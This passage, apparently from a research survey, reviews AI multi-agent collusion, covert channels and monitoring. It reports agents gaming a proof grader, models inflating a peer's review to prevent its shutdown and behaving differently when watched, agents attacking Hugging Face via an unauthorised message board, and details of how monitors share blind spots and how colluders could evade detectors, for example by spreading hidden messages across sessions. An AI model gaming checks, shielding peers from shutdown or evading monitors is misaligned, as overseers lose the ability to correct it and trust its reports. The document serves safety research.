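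If these agents were colluding, a monitor that read their explanations would have missed more than 99% of it, but there may have been little collusion to miss. Two agents that each accepted unverified work 28% of the time, regardless of what the other did, would produce about the same total, because at least one of them would accept it in 48% of rounds. Rose and colleagues say further analysis is needed to tell deliberate collusion from poor judgement. Probes trained on instructed collusion detected these rounds weakly or not at all, which is compatible with either explanation. A better test would give both agents enough information to check the work, then measure whether they still passed bad work more often for a partner that had passed theirs.

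One agent can also favour another without any agreement. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The results suggest that a supervising model may inflate another model's performance review if a bad review could lead to that model being shut down. The supervised model does not have to ask for this or know about it, so reading the messages between the two might reveal nothing.

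### Agents forbidden to collude

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their market under two further regimes. In one, each firm's instructions banned collusion and market division, but nothing enforced the ban. In the other, a program monitored the market and issued public warnings, fines and suspensions. Each regime had 90 runs.

| Regime | Average grade (0 to 4) | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
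|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

With the written ban, the number of severe runs fell from 45 to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ban may have helped with Grok-4 Fast, whose average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs.

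Penalties worked much better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same trade-off between gain, penalty and detection rate as the earlier argument for why hiding can benefit an agent, but they leave out false alarms. In the experiment, fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.

In 81 of the 90 runs, the firms drew at least one warning or penalty, so the penalties corrected their behaviour more than they deterred it from the start. The program also measured market concentration and specialisation, which determine the grade, so a lower grade shows that the firms avoided what the program penalised. They might have found another way to collude if the market had offered one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

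A warning had a much larger effect in the card and apple games than in the market. The larger models almost always turned down the secret channel once the offer mentioned ethical concerns, probably because they faced a single yes-or-no question with the objection beside it. In the market, no single choice of quantity amounts to collusion, and each one can look like ordinary business. Secret collusion through the wording of messages seems closer to the market case. In the confidentiality game of Dineen and colleagues, for example, agents that shared a score learned to pass on a secret that one of them had been told to protect, using updates that looked routine.

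Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) shows how a ban can fail in a large group. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library that stored every accepted proof. The researchers told them not to cheat and warned that the system would detect and reject cheating, but only the program that graded the proofs enforced the rule. The first agent to submit an accepted proof claimed the problem permanently, so honest agents lost any problem that a cheating agent claimed first.

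The agents had solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour when one of them found a flaw in the grader. It used the flaw to get false proofs accepted, and these went into the library like any other proofs. Agents searching the library for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it. In less than half an hour, the grader had accepted proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, and another five cheated after first refusing. One of the five reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another 24 agents objected and, without being asked, audited the false proofs, warned their peers, filed complaints and organised a boycott. The other 62 never noticed the cheating, so 14 of the 38 that noticed it joined in. The behaviour recurred in independent runs, though at least one agent guessed that it was in a test, which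 may have affected what it did.

The cheating agents broke a rule, but they did not need to collude to do so. They were competing for the same problems, and an agent could learn the trick from the library without any agreement. They shared a channel that everybody could read, and the objectors used it to expose them. The objectors' complaints had no effect during the run because nobody was monitoring the address they wrote to.

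The DeepMind researchers, quoted in The Indian Express, argue that agents deprived of legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, so operators should provide attractive channels that they can audit. But the agents in their experiment had open channels, so the experiment does not show what the same agents would have done without them.

### Channels that nobody was watching

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

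The agents used an unmonitored channel rather than steganography. They did not need to disguise their messages, because OpenAI was not expecting any. The board was still a covert channel by the looser modern definition, because the agents had built it from something meant for another purpose. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The delay suggests that nobody was reading the board at the time. An ordinary monitor with access to the board could have seen the agents coordinating without having to decode anything.

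The incident doesn't exactly fit any of the four conditions, because the agents had a test to pass and their operator had tried to isolate them with a barrier rather than an instruction. It is still the clearest case of agents communicating on a large scale when their operator intended them not to communicate at all and nobody had designed the test to find out whether they would.

That message board may not be the only one. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses the discovery of another used by OpenAI agents. Clark writes that emergent communication was among the things that worried him most about both incidents. The Next Web mentions OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki to talk to each other, which may be the same case.

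### Inclination to coordinate and inclination to hide

There is fairly strong evidence that agents are inclined to coordinate when it helps with a task and no one enforces a rule against it. This inclination appears in models from several companies, and in an incident that nobody had set up to look for it. It is far from universal, because many of DeepMind's agents objected and a change of wording was enough to turn acceptance into refusal.

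There is much less evidence that agents are inclined to hide messages inside innocent ones. Agents that coordinated unprompted mostly wrote in plain language or did not write to each other at all. They had little reason to hide their messages, because no monitor was reading the channels they used or, in DeepMind's case, acting on what appeared there. These cases therefore cannot show what the same agents would do if a monitor read every message and penalised collusion. The game of Dineen and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because a monitor did block suspicious updates, but the game also rewarded the agents for every secret that got through.

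None of these incidents is a documented case of steganographic collusion outside an experiment. Rose and colleagues, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, still describe steganography between agents as something that could make such incidents worse. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there has been none. METR could study the messages on OpenAI's board because they were readable, but successful hidden messages would look like ordinary traffic in the same logs.

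## When the monitor is a model of the same kind

People could not have kept up with all the messages on the OpenAI agents' board, even if someone had been assigned to read them. An operator who wants every message checked before delivery needs a program to do it, which in practice is often another language model. That model has to be capable, because a weak one may not follow what a strong agent is doing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that as models improve, people find it harder to spot their mistakes and may leave more of the checking to other models.

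An operator's most capable model is often the one already running its agents, and using it again as the monitor is convenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own changes. Asking the same model a follow-up question also takes less computation, because the software can reuse the processing it has already done on the text.

A same-family monitor is a copy or close relative of the model it watches. The operator monitors an agent because its training may have left it with a fault or a goal that nobody noticed. A copy has had the same training, so any reason to distrust the agent is also a reason to distrust the monitor. The monitor may overlook the same things as the agent, be lenient towards work like its own, or deliberately cooperate with the agent.

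### What a second monitor is worth

Suppose an operator uses two monitors, each of which misses 10% of colluding messages. If their errors are independent, the second catches nine in ten of the messages that the first missed, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they fail on the same messages, the second monitor adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each monitor misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the pair misses

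*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation *ρ* | Missed by both, per 1,000 colluding messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of messages that get past both monitors.

Raw agreement between two models is a poor guide to this correlation. As Goel and colleagues note, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, simply because both are usually right. They start from an existing measure that removes chance agreement:

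*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if they were independent. For the two monitors above, tested on colluding messages, *c*_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of the messages, *k* is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. When two monitors have the same miss rate, *k* equals *ρ*, so this pair misses 55 messages in 1,000. The second monitor therefore catches less than half of the messages the first one misses, although 91% agreement may sound unremarkable for two good monitors.

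### Common blind spots

Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of four-option exam questions, pairs from a group of 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a second set, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second.

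Accuracy mattered more than the company on the first set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. An operator who replaces one leading model with another company's may therefore gain less independence than expected. Some of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question count as sharing a mistake. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

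These figures can't be put directly into the formula for two monitors. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, but a monitor that wrongly passes a message has only one way to be wrong. Monitoring depends on how often both monitors miss the same message. The models were also answering exam questions rather than looking for hidden messages, and they date from 2025 or earlier. The studies give good reason to expect some correlation between current monitors, but they don't support any particular value.

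Shared mistakes can also look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The judge never saw which model's answers it was marking, so favouritism cannot explain the result.

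When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers using only their own knowledge, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled theirs. The correlation averaged 0.84. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. One Qwen model rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The study shows only a correlation. To show that similarity raises the scores, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

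### Leniency towards one's own work

A monitor can also recognise a fault and judge it too kindly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles, and all three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the versions that did this better also favoured their own summaries more strongly.

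A monitor rarely has two versions of a message to compare, and recognising its own writing from a single text is harder. All three models did worse at this, and GPT-4 was very reluctant to identify any text as its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found the same reluctance in most of the newer models it tested. When asked to pick a text's author from a list of ten models, the newer models performed close to chance. A monitor that tried to let through everything its copies wrote would therefore often fail to recognise their messages from the text alone.

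*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) questions some of the evidence for self-preference. A judge that cannot answer a question may be unsure which of two answers is better and pick its own wrong one by chance. Researchers who count every such choice as favouritism will overestimate the bias.

Models may also favour their own text because they usually find it predictable, and they tend to give predictable text higher scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing texts that were about equally predictable. It measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that judges favour their own text. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. It was 1.88 for programming tasks where judges recognised their own work. Predictability therefore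 does not explain all of the preference for a model's own code, though little preference remained in the health answers.

Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate the same action in two settings, which avoided differences in quality and style. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, or as the model's own earlier output. Ratings were often more favourable when the action appeared as the model's own output, though not for every model on every task.

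For code written by GPT-5, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. When GPT-5 wrote and rated a patch in the same response, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because it rated its faulty patches too highly. In another test, a model became five times as likely to approve a patch it had written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the code. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

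An operator can avoid this bias fairly easily by giving the action to the monitor in a new conversation, even if the monitor is a copy of the agent. But an ordinary test may not reveal the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them itself, its AUROC was still 0.99. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on fixed examples written by somebody else could therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent would monitor itself in use. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they do not show how large the effect would be in an agent's long working session.

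A monitor's verdict can also depend on what will happen to the agent it judges. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports the experiments behind Fortune's account of supervising models that protected their peers. In one task, a model had to grade another agent's financial results. The results showed steady losses that deserved a C, but a C would lead to the agent's shutdown. All eight models tested protected peers in at least some scenarios, although nobody had asked them to. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did so openly, refusing the task and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

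*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiments on five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The paper also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, and the four models in this test protected the employee about as much as the AI.

If models protect people and AI systems alike, the leniency does not come from loyalty to copies, and a monitor from another company may be just as lenient. Not telling the monitor what happens to a flagged agent might help more than switching to such a monitor. But a monitor that can open files may find this out anyway, just as some models in the experiments found records of their past dealings with the peer.

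### Signals between agent and monitor

Blind spots and leniency don't require an agreement between an agent and its monitor, but deliberate cooperation does. If the agent marks the messages that the monitor should let through, as in the earlier example of the faulty patches, the monitor has to recognize the mark. Two copies of the same model may already share such a code because each would predict that the other makes the same choices.

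They might not even need the mark. Khullar and colleagues describe an older hypothesis that a scheming monitor could approve any bad action it thinks came from a copy of itself, unless it thinks the action is a test. The monitor would have to recognise its copies, which models have so far done poorly from text alone. An operator could accidentally make this easier, for example by labelling each message with the name of the model that wrote it.

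In the incident game of Dineen and colleagues, the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked a larger share of the final updates from the two Claude models than of those from OpenAI models. This is some indirect evidence of favouritism towards OpenAI models, but the Claude models may have written more suspicious updates. Giving all the updates to a Claude monitor as well would help to separate these explanations.

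### Whether capable systems can be kept from colluding

Eric Drexler thinks that operators can readily prevent collusion. He made this argument about AI systems that answer questions at a superhuman level in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's language-model agents existed, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, without assuming that any single system is trustworthy. The last column below applies these conditions to one agent watched by one copy of itself.

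| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Agent and one same-family monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion can continue | Collusion fails | Collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Same training, different instructions |
| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels | The monitor reads every message |
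| Decisions | Repeated and observable | Single and hard to observe | Usually repeated |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared | Depends on what the operator reveals |

A monitor from the same model family as the agent is close to the worst arrangement by these criteria. Its one clear advantage is that either model can end the collusion by being honest.

Drexler would add more critics with different training, information and goals, so that any one of them could expose the others. These differences protect as much as the number of critics does. Suppose ten critics each have a 90% chance of going along with a plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it remains 90%.

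He also argues that this design is practical because developers have other reasons to adopt it. Competing proposals and varied reviewers improve answers, and a system needs only the information relevant to its task. A model with no memory of earlier problems also has less opportunity to build up cooperation over time.

Critics reply that these measures may not hold against systems much more capable than their operators. If all the systems would do better by cooperating, they have a reason to look for a way around whatever divides them, and they may find one the operator has not thought of. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

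The clearest case is a monitor deciding whether to report an agent that is a copy of itself. If both have the same goals, the monitor can work out what would serve the agent's goals by considering what would serve its own in the agent's place. It can also expect other copies in its position to decide as it does, so its own silence is good evidence that they will stay silent too. Neither inference requires a hidden message that someone could intercept.

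Drexler's argument is strongest if a model's goals come from its role rather than its training, so that a model assigned to find faults really tries to find them. Critics worry that a capable model might follow the role only as long as it suited some other goal, which all its copies would share. Developers currently have no reliable way to train two models to have exactly opposed goals. Even people convinced by Drexler's case may accept that it needs a large, carefully designed group of models, and that two very capable systems with unrestricted contact would probably collude.

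Experiments with current models give each side some support. DeepMind's agents all ran on the same model, yet some cheated while others tried to expose them, so copies with different experiences can act against each other. In the card and apple games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused GPT-4.1's offers of an alliance, as Drexler would hope a different kind of system would. In the simulated market, however, using two different models made little difference. All of these systems were far less capable than the ones the two sides mainly disagree about.

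### Testing a monitor's honesty

An operator can check a monitor by giving it cases already known to be bad. If an honest monitor should flag 90% of them, it would flag fewer than 84 out of 100 only about 2% of the time, so a lower count is a reason to investigate. The operator needs a sound estimate of the expected rate, which may differ from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates against known answers for each pair of model and judge. For a same-family monitor, the operator should therefore test bad cases written by the monitor's copies alongside equally difficult ones written by other models. If the monitor misses more of its copies' cases, the operator has found a weakness, though the comparison won't show whether it comes from a blind spot, leniency or collusion.

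The test cases must also resemble the messages the agents actually exchange. A monitor that lets bad messages through only when they are marked will still flag unmarked test cases at the normal rate. An operator can check for this by having an unrelated monitor reread the messages the first one passed. Suppose the first monitor flagged 30 messages that people later confirmed as bad, and the second finds 20 more among those the first passed. The first monitor has then caught at most 30 out of 50, or 60%, far below the expected 90%.

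People have to check the second monitor's findings. If it raises false alarms on 1% of innocent messages, it will flag about nine or ten of every 950 innocent messages, which could outnumber the bad messages that an honest first monitor missed. Agreement between the two monitors is also weak evidence if they share blind spots. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. An operator should therefore measure how similar two monitors' mistakes are before treating them as unrelated.

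A monitor that recognises a test can pass it without being honest in normal use. For example, a monitor might flag 90% of bad cases when it recognises a test and none otherwise. If it recognises 80 of 100 bad test cases, it will flag about 72 and fail. If it recognises 95, it will flag about 85 or 86 and usually pass. If it recognises all 100, its results will match those of an honest monitor. In all three cases, it will catch nothing in normal use. A larger test would expose the monitor that recognises 95% of test cases, but not one that recognises all of them.

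In one of Potter and colleagues' tasks, some models graded a peer accurately when they expected to be monitored and inflated its scores when they did not. The models were told whether they were being monitored, so the task does not show how well they could have worked that out themselves. When a monitor passes a test, the result shows that it can detect the bad cases in that test, but it is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the monitor could not tell the test from its ordinary work.

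A failed test is more informative, but it does not prove that the monitor is colluding. Khullar and colleagues found collusion-like failures in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, and changing how the action was presented prevented most of them. An operator who finds such a failure should first present the same cases in a new conversation and see whether the ratings change.

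## Detecting hidden messages from text and behaviour

An honest monitor is of little use if it cannot find hidden messages. It can look for them in the text or in what the agents do after reading it.

### Comparing text with normal writing

Statistical detectors start from a sample of innocent text. Some count features a researcher chose, such as how often one word follows another, and others train a model to find the features. Both flag text that differs from the sample. The monitor in the earlier "Thanks" example did this very well, but it had the exact rate at which honest agents write "Thanks". If its sample had come from a different model that writes "Thanks" as often as the hiding agent did, it would have passed the hiding agent and flagged the honest ones.

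Operators of working agents can easily make this mistake because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, they lack a reliable sample of innocent text. A sender can also hide information through its choice of what to report, without altering any wording. If an agent could truthfully report any one of four facts, its choice conveys two bits, and a detector that looks for altered wording would miss them.

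A language-model judge needs no sample of normal text, but it relies on its own impression of what such text looks like. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), three people and GPT-5.4 rated 36 conversations between agents for signs of collusion, on a scale from 0 to 5. With instructions to rate simply whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking matched the people's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. With instructions to rate attempts to tamper with or manipulate other agents' decisions, the correlation was about 0.4. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as another person would have, though 36 conversations are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

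Those agents discussed their plans in plain language, so the judge's agreement with people shows only that it can recognise open collusion. If a message is hidden, people and judges may both miss it. For example, the monitor in the incident game of Dineen and colleagues let through all of GPT-5.6 Sol's final updates. No comparison with innocent writing could detect a message hidden with a perfectly secure scheme.

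Training can also leave a model with odd phrases that serve no purpose, and a judge that treats odd wording as evidence of a hidden message will flag them. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of reasoning by OpenAI's model o3 with strange word choices, and say it is unclear whether the model was encoding something. A judge may also respond to style. In the conversations that Nakamura and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and giving two of its agents a private channel did not raise the judge's score. The score did rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote at greater length but was also more willing to coordinate, so the logs don't show how much either difference contributed.

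### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues look for hidden messages by measuring what a message enables its readers to do, which doesn't require knowing what normal text looks like. They assume that agents hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help a reader who has the code more than a reader who doesn't.

Suppose a reader has to answer a question whose correct answer is *Y*. It already has some information *X*, and it may also see a message *Z*. A scoring rule *u* rates its answers, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Let *V* be the set of methods the reader could use to turn what it sees into an answer, which depends on its ability and on any code it knows. Its best average scores without and with the message are

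*U*(*Y* | *X*) = max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))]

*U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = max E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))],

where E is the average over many cases and each maximum runs over the methods *d* in *V*. The usable information in the message is the reader's gain from seeing it:

*I* = *U*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*(*Y* | *X*).

Usable information differs from the mutual information used earlier, which ignores how hard a message is to read. A message in French has no usable information for a reader who knows only English, however much information it contains.

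The test then compares two readers. One is the receiver. The other is the sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't have the code. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel).

With right-or-wrong scoring, Δ is a number of percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

Δ / *I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(sentinel) / *I*(receiver),

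which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can get at. It is 0 if both readers gain equally and 1 if the sentinel gains nothing.

The incident game provides a good example, because the receiver and a fresh copy of the same model read the same updates. Dineen and colleagues did not calculate a steganographic gap, so the arithmetic below is not theirs, but it uses their figures for Sol:

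| | Receiver, with its history | Sentinel, without the history |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the update | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| Success by guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Gain | 73.8 points | 1.2 points |

The gap is 73.8 − 1.2 = 72.6 points, and the normalised gap is 72.6 / 73.8, or 0.98. Nearly all of what the updates revealed about the malicious connection was available only to a reader with the history. Since both readers are the same model, a difference in ability can't explain the gap. In another control, the receiver kept its history but read the same standard reply for every connection, and it was right 27.5% of the time. Using that figure as the receiver's starting point lowers the gap to 70.1 points and leaves the normalised gap at 0.98.

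An operator would need very few messages to notice a gap this large. A reader guessing among four options gets at least seven out of ten messages right only 0.35% of the time, whereas Sol with its history would almost always do so. For a weaker code that the receiver reads correctly 35% of the time, the operator would need about 260 independent messages to have a 90% chance of detecting it at a 1% false-alarm rate.

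The normalised gap is meaningless when the receiver gains nothing. When Claude Sonnet 5 was the sender, the monitor blocked most of the updates, and the receiver was right 3.8% of the time with its history and 30.6% without it. The formula gives 1.26 for this case, above its intended maximum, which looks like strong evidence of a code. The ordinary gap is −26.8 points, which correctly suggests that the receiver had no advantage.

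### Tests with planted codes

Anwar and colleagues considered current models too weak at hiding messages to provide natural test cases, so they planted their own codes. In most of the tests, the hidden message is in reasoning that a model writes for itself, so the sender and receiver are the same model.

In the simplest test, the model Qwen2.5-14B read its own reasoning about sums, exam questions and coin flips, while a second copy, the sentinel, read the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap between how much the reasoning helped each copy rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. With a much smaller Qwen model as the sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the weaker model benefited more from any readable reasoning, so the test can miss a real code if the sentinel is poorly matched.

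In a second test, the researchers trained models to track a coin through a series of flips using code words for heads and tails.

| Code words the receiver had learned | Code words the sentinel had learned | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Four | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

The sentinel lacks two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that has half the code may be able to infer the rest from context. When the researchers made sentinels reason for longer about the two-word code, the gap shrank and the sentinels stated what the code words meant more often.

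The most realistic hidden code came from a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on enciphered reasoning. The model wrote programs with a backdoor, a hidden function that a secret input activates, and the readers had to recover that input from the model's reasoning. The gap grew as the researchers increased the training from 2,000 examples to 6,000. It was smaller with GPT-4.1 models as sentinels than with GPT-5 models, possibly because models of one family share tendencies that help them read each other's cipher, or because the newer models have stricter safeguards. If the first explanation is right, a model from the suspect model's family may be a useful sentinel, though it would be risky as the only monitor. A sentinel that shares the hidden code would also reduce the gap to zero, so an operator should use an unrelated model as well.

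The result also depends on the question the readers have to answer. The cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap stayed near zero when the readers had to solve the original problem, because the numbers were enough to solve it, but rose sharply when they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test. An operator who only checks whether readers can solve the problem can therefore miss a hidden message.

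In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, then used the summary to predict the decision, which in this artificial data depended on nationality. The receiver and the sentinel, an ordinary model, both predicted about 88% of decisions correctly, and the sentinel gained roughly twice as much from the summary as the receiver did. By this definition the summaries were not steganographic, because the sentinel could read the signal too. An operator who had forbidden the model to use nationality would still have a problem, because the gap measures only whether information is hidden, not whether the sender was allowed to pass it on.

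The researchers then tested six codes for signalling an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. The receiver had learned the code, while the sentinel had trained only on ordinary summaries. The applicant's finances predict the decision only about 70% of the time, so a code that reveals nationality should give the receiver an advantage of about 30 percentage points over the sentinel.

| What varied with nationality | Receiver correct | Sentinel correct | Gap in points |
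|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Style of lists | 100% | 66% | 34 |
| Choice between two words | 100% | 73% | 28 |
| Grammatical voice | 100% | 74% | 27 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 52% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 72% | 28 |

All six codes produced a clear gap, but two of the gaps are suspiciously large. The summaries with unusual headings were longer and more hedged than those the sentinel had trained on, and it approved nearly every application. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points, so a third of the original gap came from unfamiliar writing rather than from the code. The larger gap for the invented risk categories seems genuine, because they misled the sentinel while the receiver had learned to ignore them.

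### When the gap misleads

Anwar and colleagues define the gap between receiver and sentinel using each reader's best possible method, but they estimate it by prompting, which may not bring out either one's full ability. An innocent message looks steganographic if the sentinel underperforms, and one with hidden content looks innocent if the receiver does. The researchers suggest trying several sentinels of different ability, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is less likely to reflect only a difference in skill. Even a persistent gap can't show that the sender intended to hide anything.

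A receiver might also pretend not to understand the message. To avoid detection, it would have to perform about as well as the sentinel, since ignoring a message that plainly helps would look strange. The operator can make it harder to match the sentinel by not revealing which one it is using. But the receiver's performance depends on what it remembers, so a replay has to include its history. Sol read updates as accurately with only its latest 16 rounds in memory as with all 60, so in that game the operator would not have needed a complete record.

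To run the test, the operator must be able to replay messages to both readers and score their answers without real consequences. The hidden message must also affect the receiver's answers during the test. If a receiver stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a month later, the gap may be zero on the day the message arrives. The method doesn't need much hidden data. A single bit can produce a large gap if it decides an important question, but irrelevant hidden content produces no gap, however long it is.

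### Looking for patterns across many agents

When a group of agents colludes, there may be no single message worth replaying. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers secretly take turns winning. Each bid looks defensible, and only the sequence of winners might reveal the arrangement.

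The proposed detector is a black-box method, meaning that it needs no access to the inside of any model. It observes messages, tool calls and timing, perhaps for only some of the agents, and computes five kinds of evidence:

| What the detector computes | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between an agent's output and the outcome, over many runs | Wording or facts that predict, say, who wins an auction |
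| How far results depart from the same data with the agents' identities shuffled | Coordination between particular agents |
| Difference between the wording and a model of normal text for that situation | Codes in word choice or grammar |
| Intervals between messages and rates of action | Codes in timing |
| Variety in the order and content of tool calls | Codes in the use of tools |

A trained classifier combines these into one score. To fix the false-alarm rate, the operator scores control episodes in which nobody colluded and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them, or 0.1% for a stricter test, score above it. This rate is guaranteed only on average, and only while new innocent episodes resemble the controls. The method needs at least 99 control episodes for the 1% rate and 999 for the 0.1% rate. Like a sample of innocent text, the controls may not cover all normal behaviour. For instance,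 a supplier with unusually low costs will win more often than its rivals without colluding, and shuffling identities will make that look suspicious unless the controls include similar suppliers.

A lower false-positive rate matters when collusion is rare. If 10 episodes in 10,000 involve collusion, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 episodes and correctly flag at most 10. A detector with a 0.1% rate will wrongly flag about 10.

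So far, the paper offers a design for the detector and an argument about its limits. Nobody knows yet how many guilty episodes the detector would catch. Ghanem labels all the numbers in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced by measurements.

The planned test lets the colluders adapt. They know how the detector works but can't see its control episodes. In each round, they try several variations of their code and keep the one with the lowest detection score that still carries a minimum amount of information. They may also switch from wording to timing or tool use. The longest runs allow eight rounds. Ghanem expects detection to weaken with each round, especially if the agents can use tools freely. An adaptive test is better than one with a fixed code because a detector can do very well on a code it has already seen.

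The limit comes from the same relative entropy that Cachin used. If innocent and colluding records differ by ε, and the false-alarm rate is α, then no detector that uses those records can catch more than a share

α + √(ε/2)

of the colluders. Here ε is in natural units, of which one bit is about 0.69. In the "Thanks" example, one message had a relative entropy of 0.029 bits, or 0.020 natural units, and the monitor flagged honest agents half the time. The formula gives a ceiling of about 60%, which is what that monitor achieved. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and an ε of 0.005, the ceiling is 6%.

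That ceiling applies to whatever record the monitor considers at once. A thousand independent messages that each contribute 0.005 add up to an ε of 5, which raises the ceiling above 100%, so it no longer limits the monitor. Colluders therefore have a reason to spread a message over many sessions, because a detector that starts afresh in each session never accumulates enough evidence. Ghanem suggests linking each agent's sessions by a stable identifier. Missing data also helps colluders, because if the monitor sees only a quarter of their messages, the ceiling is half as far above the false-alarm rate.

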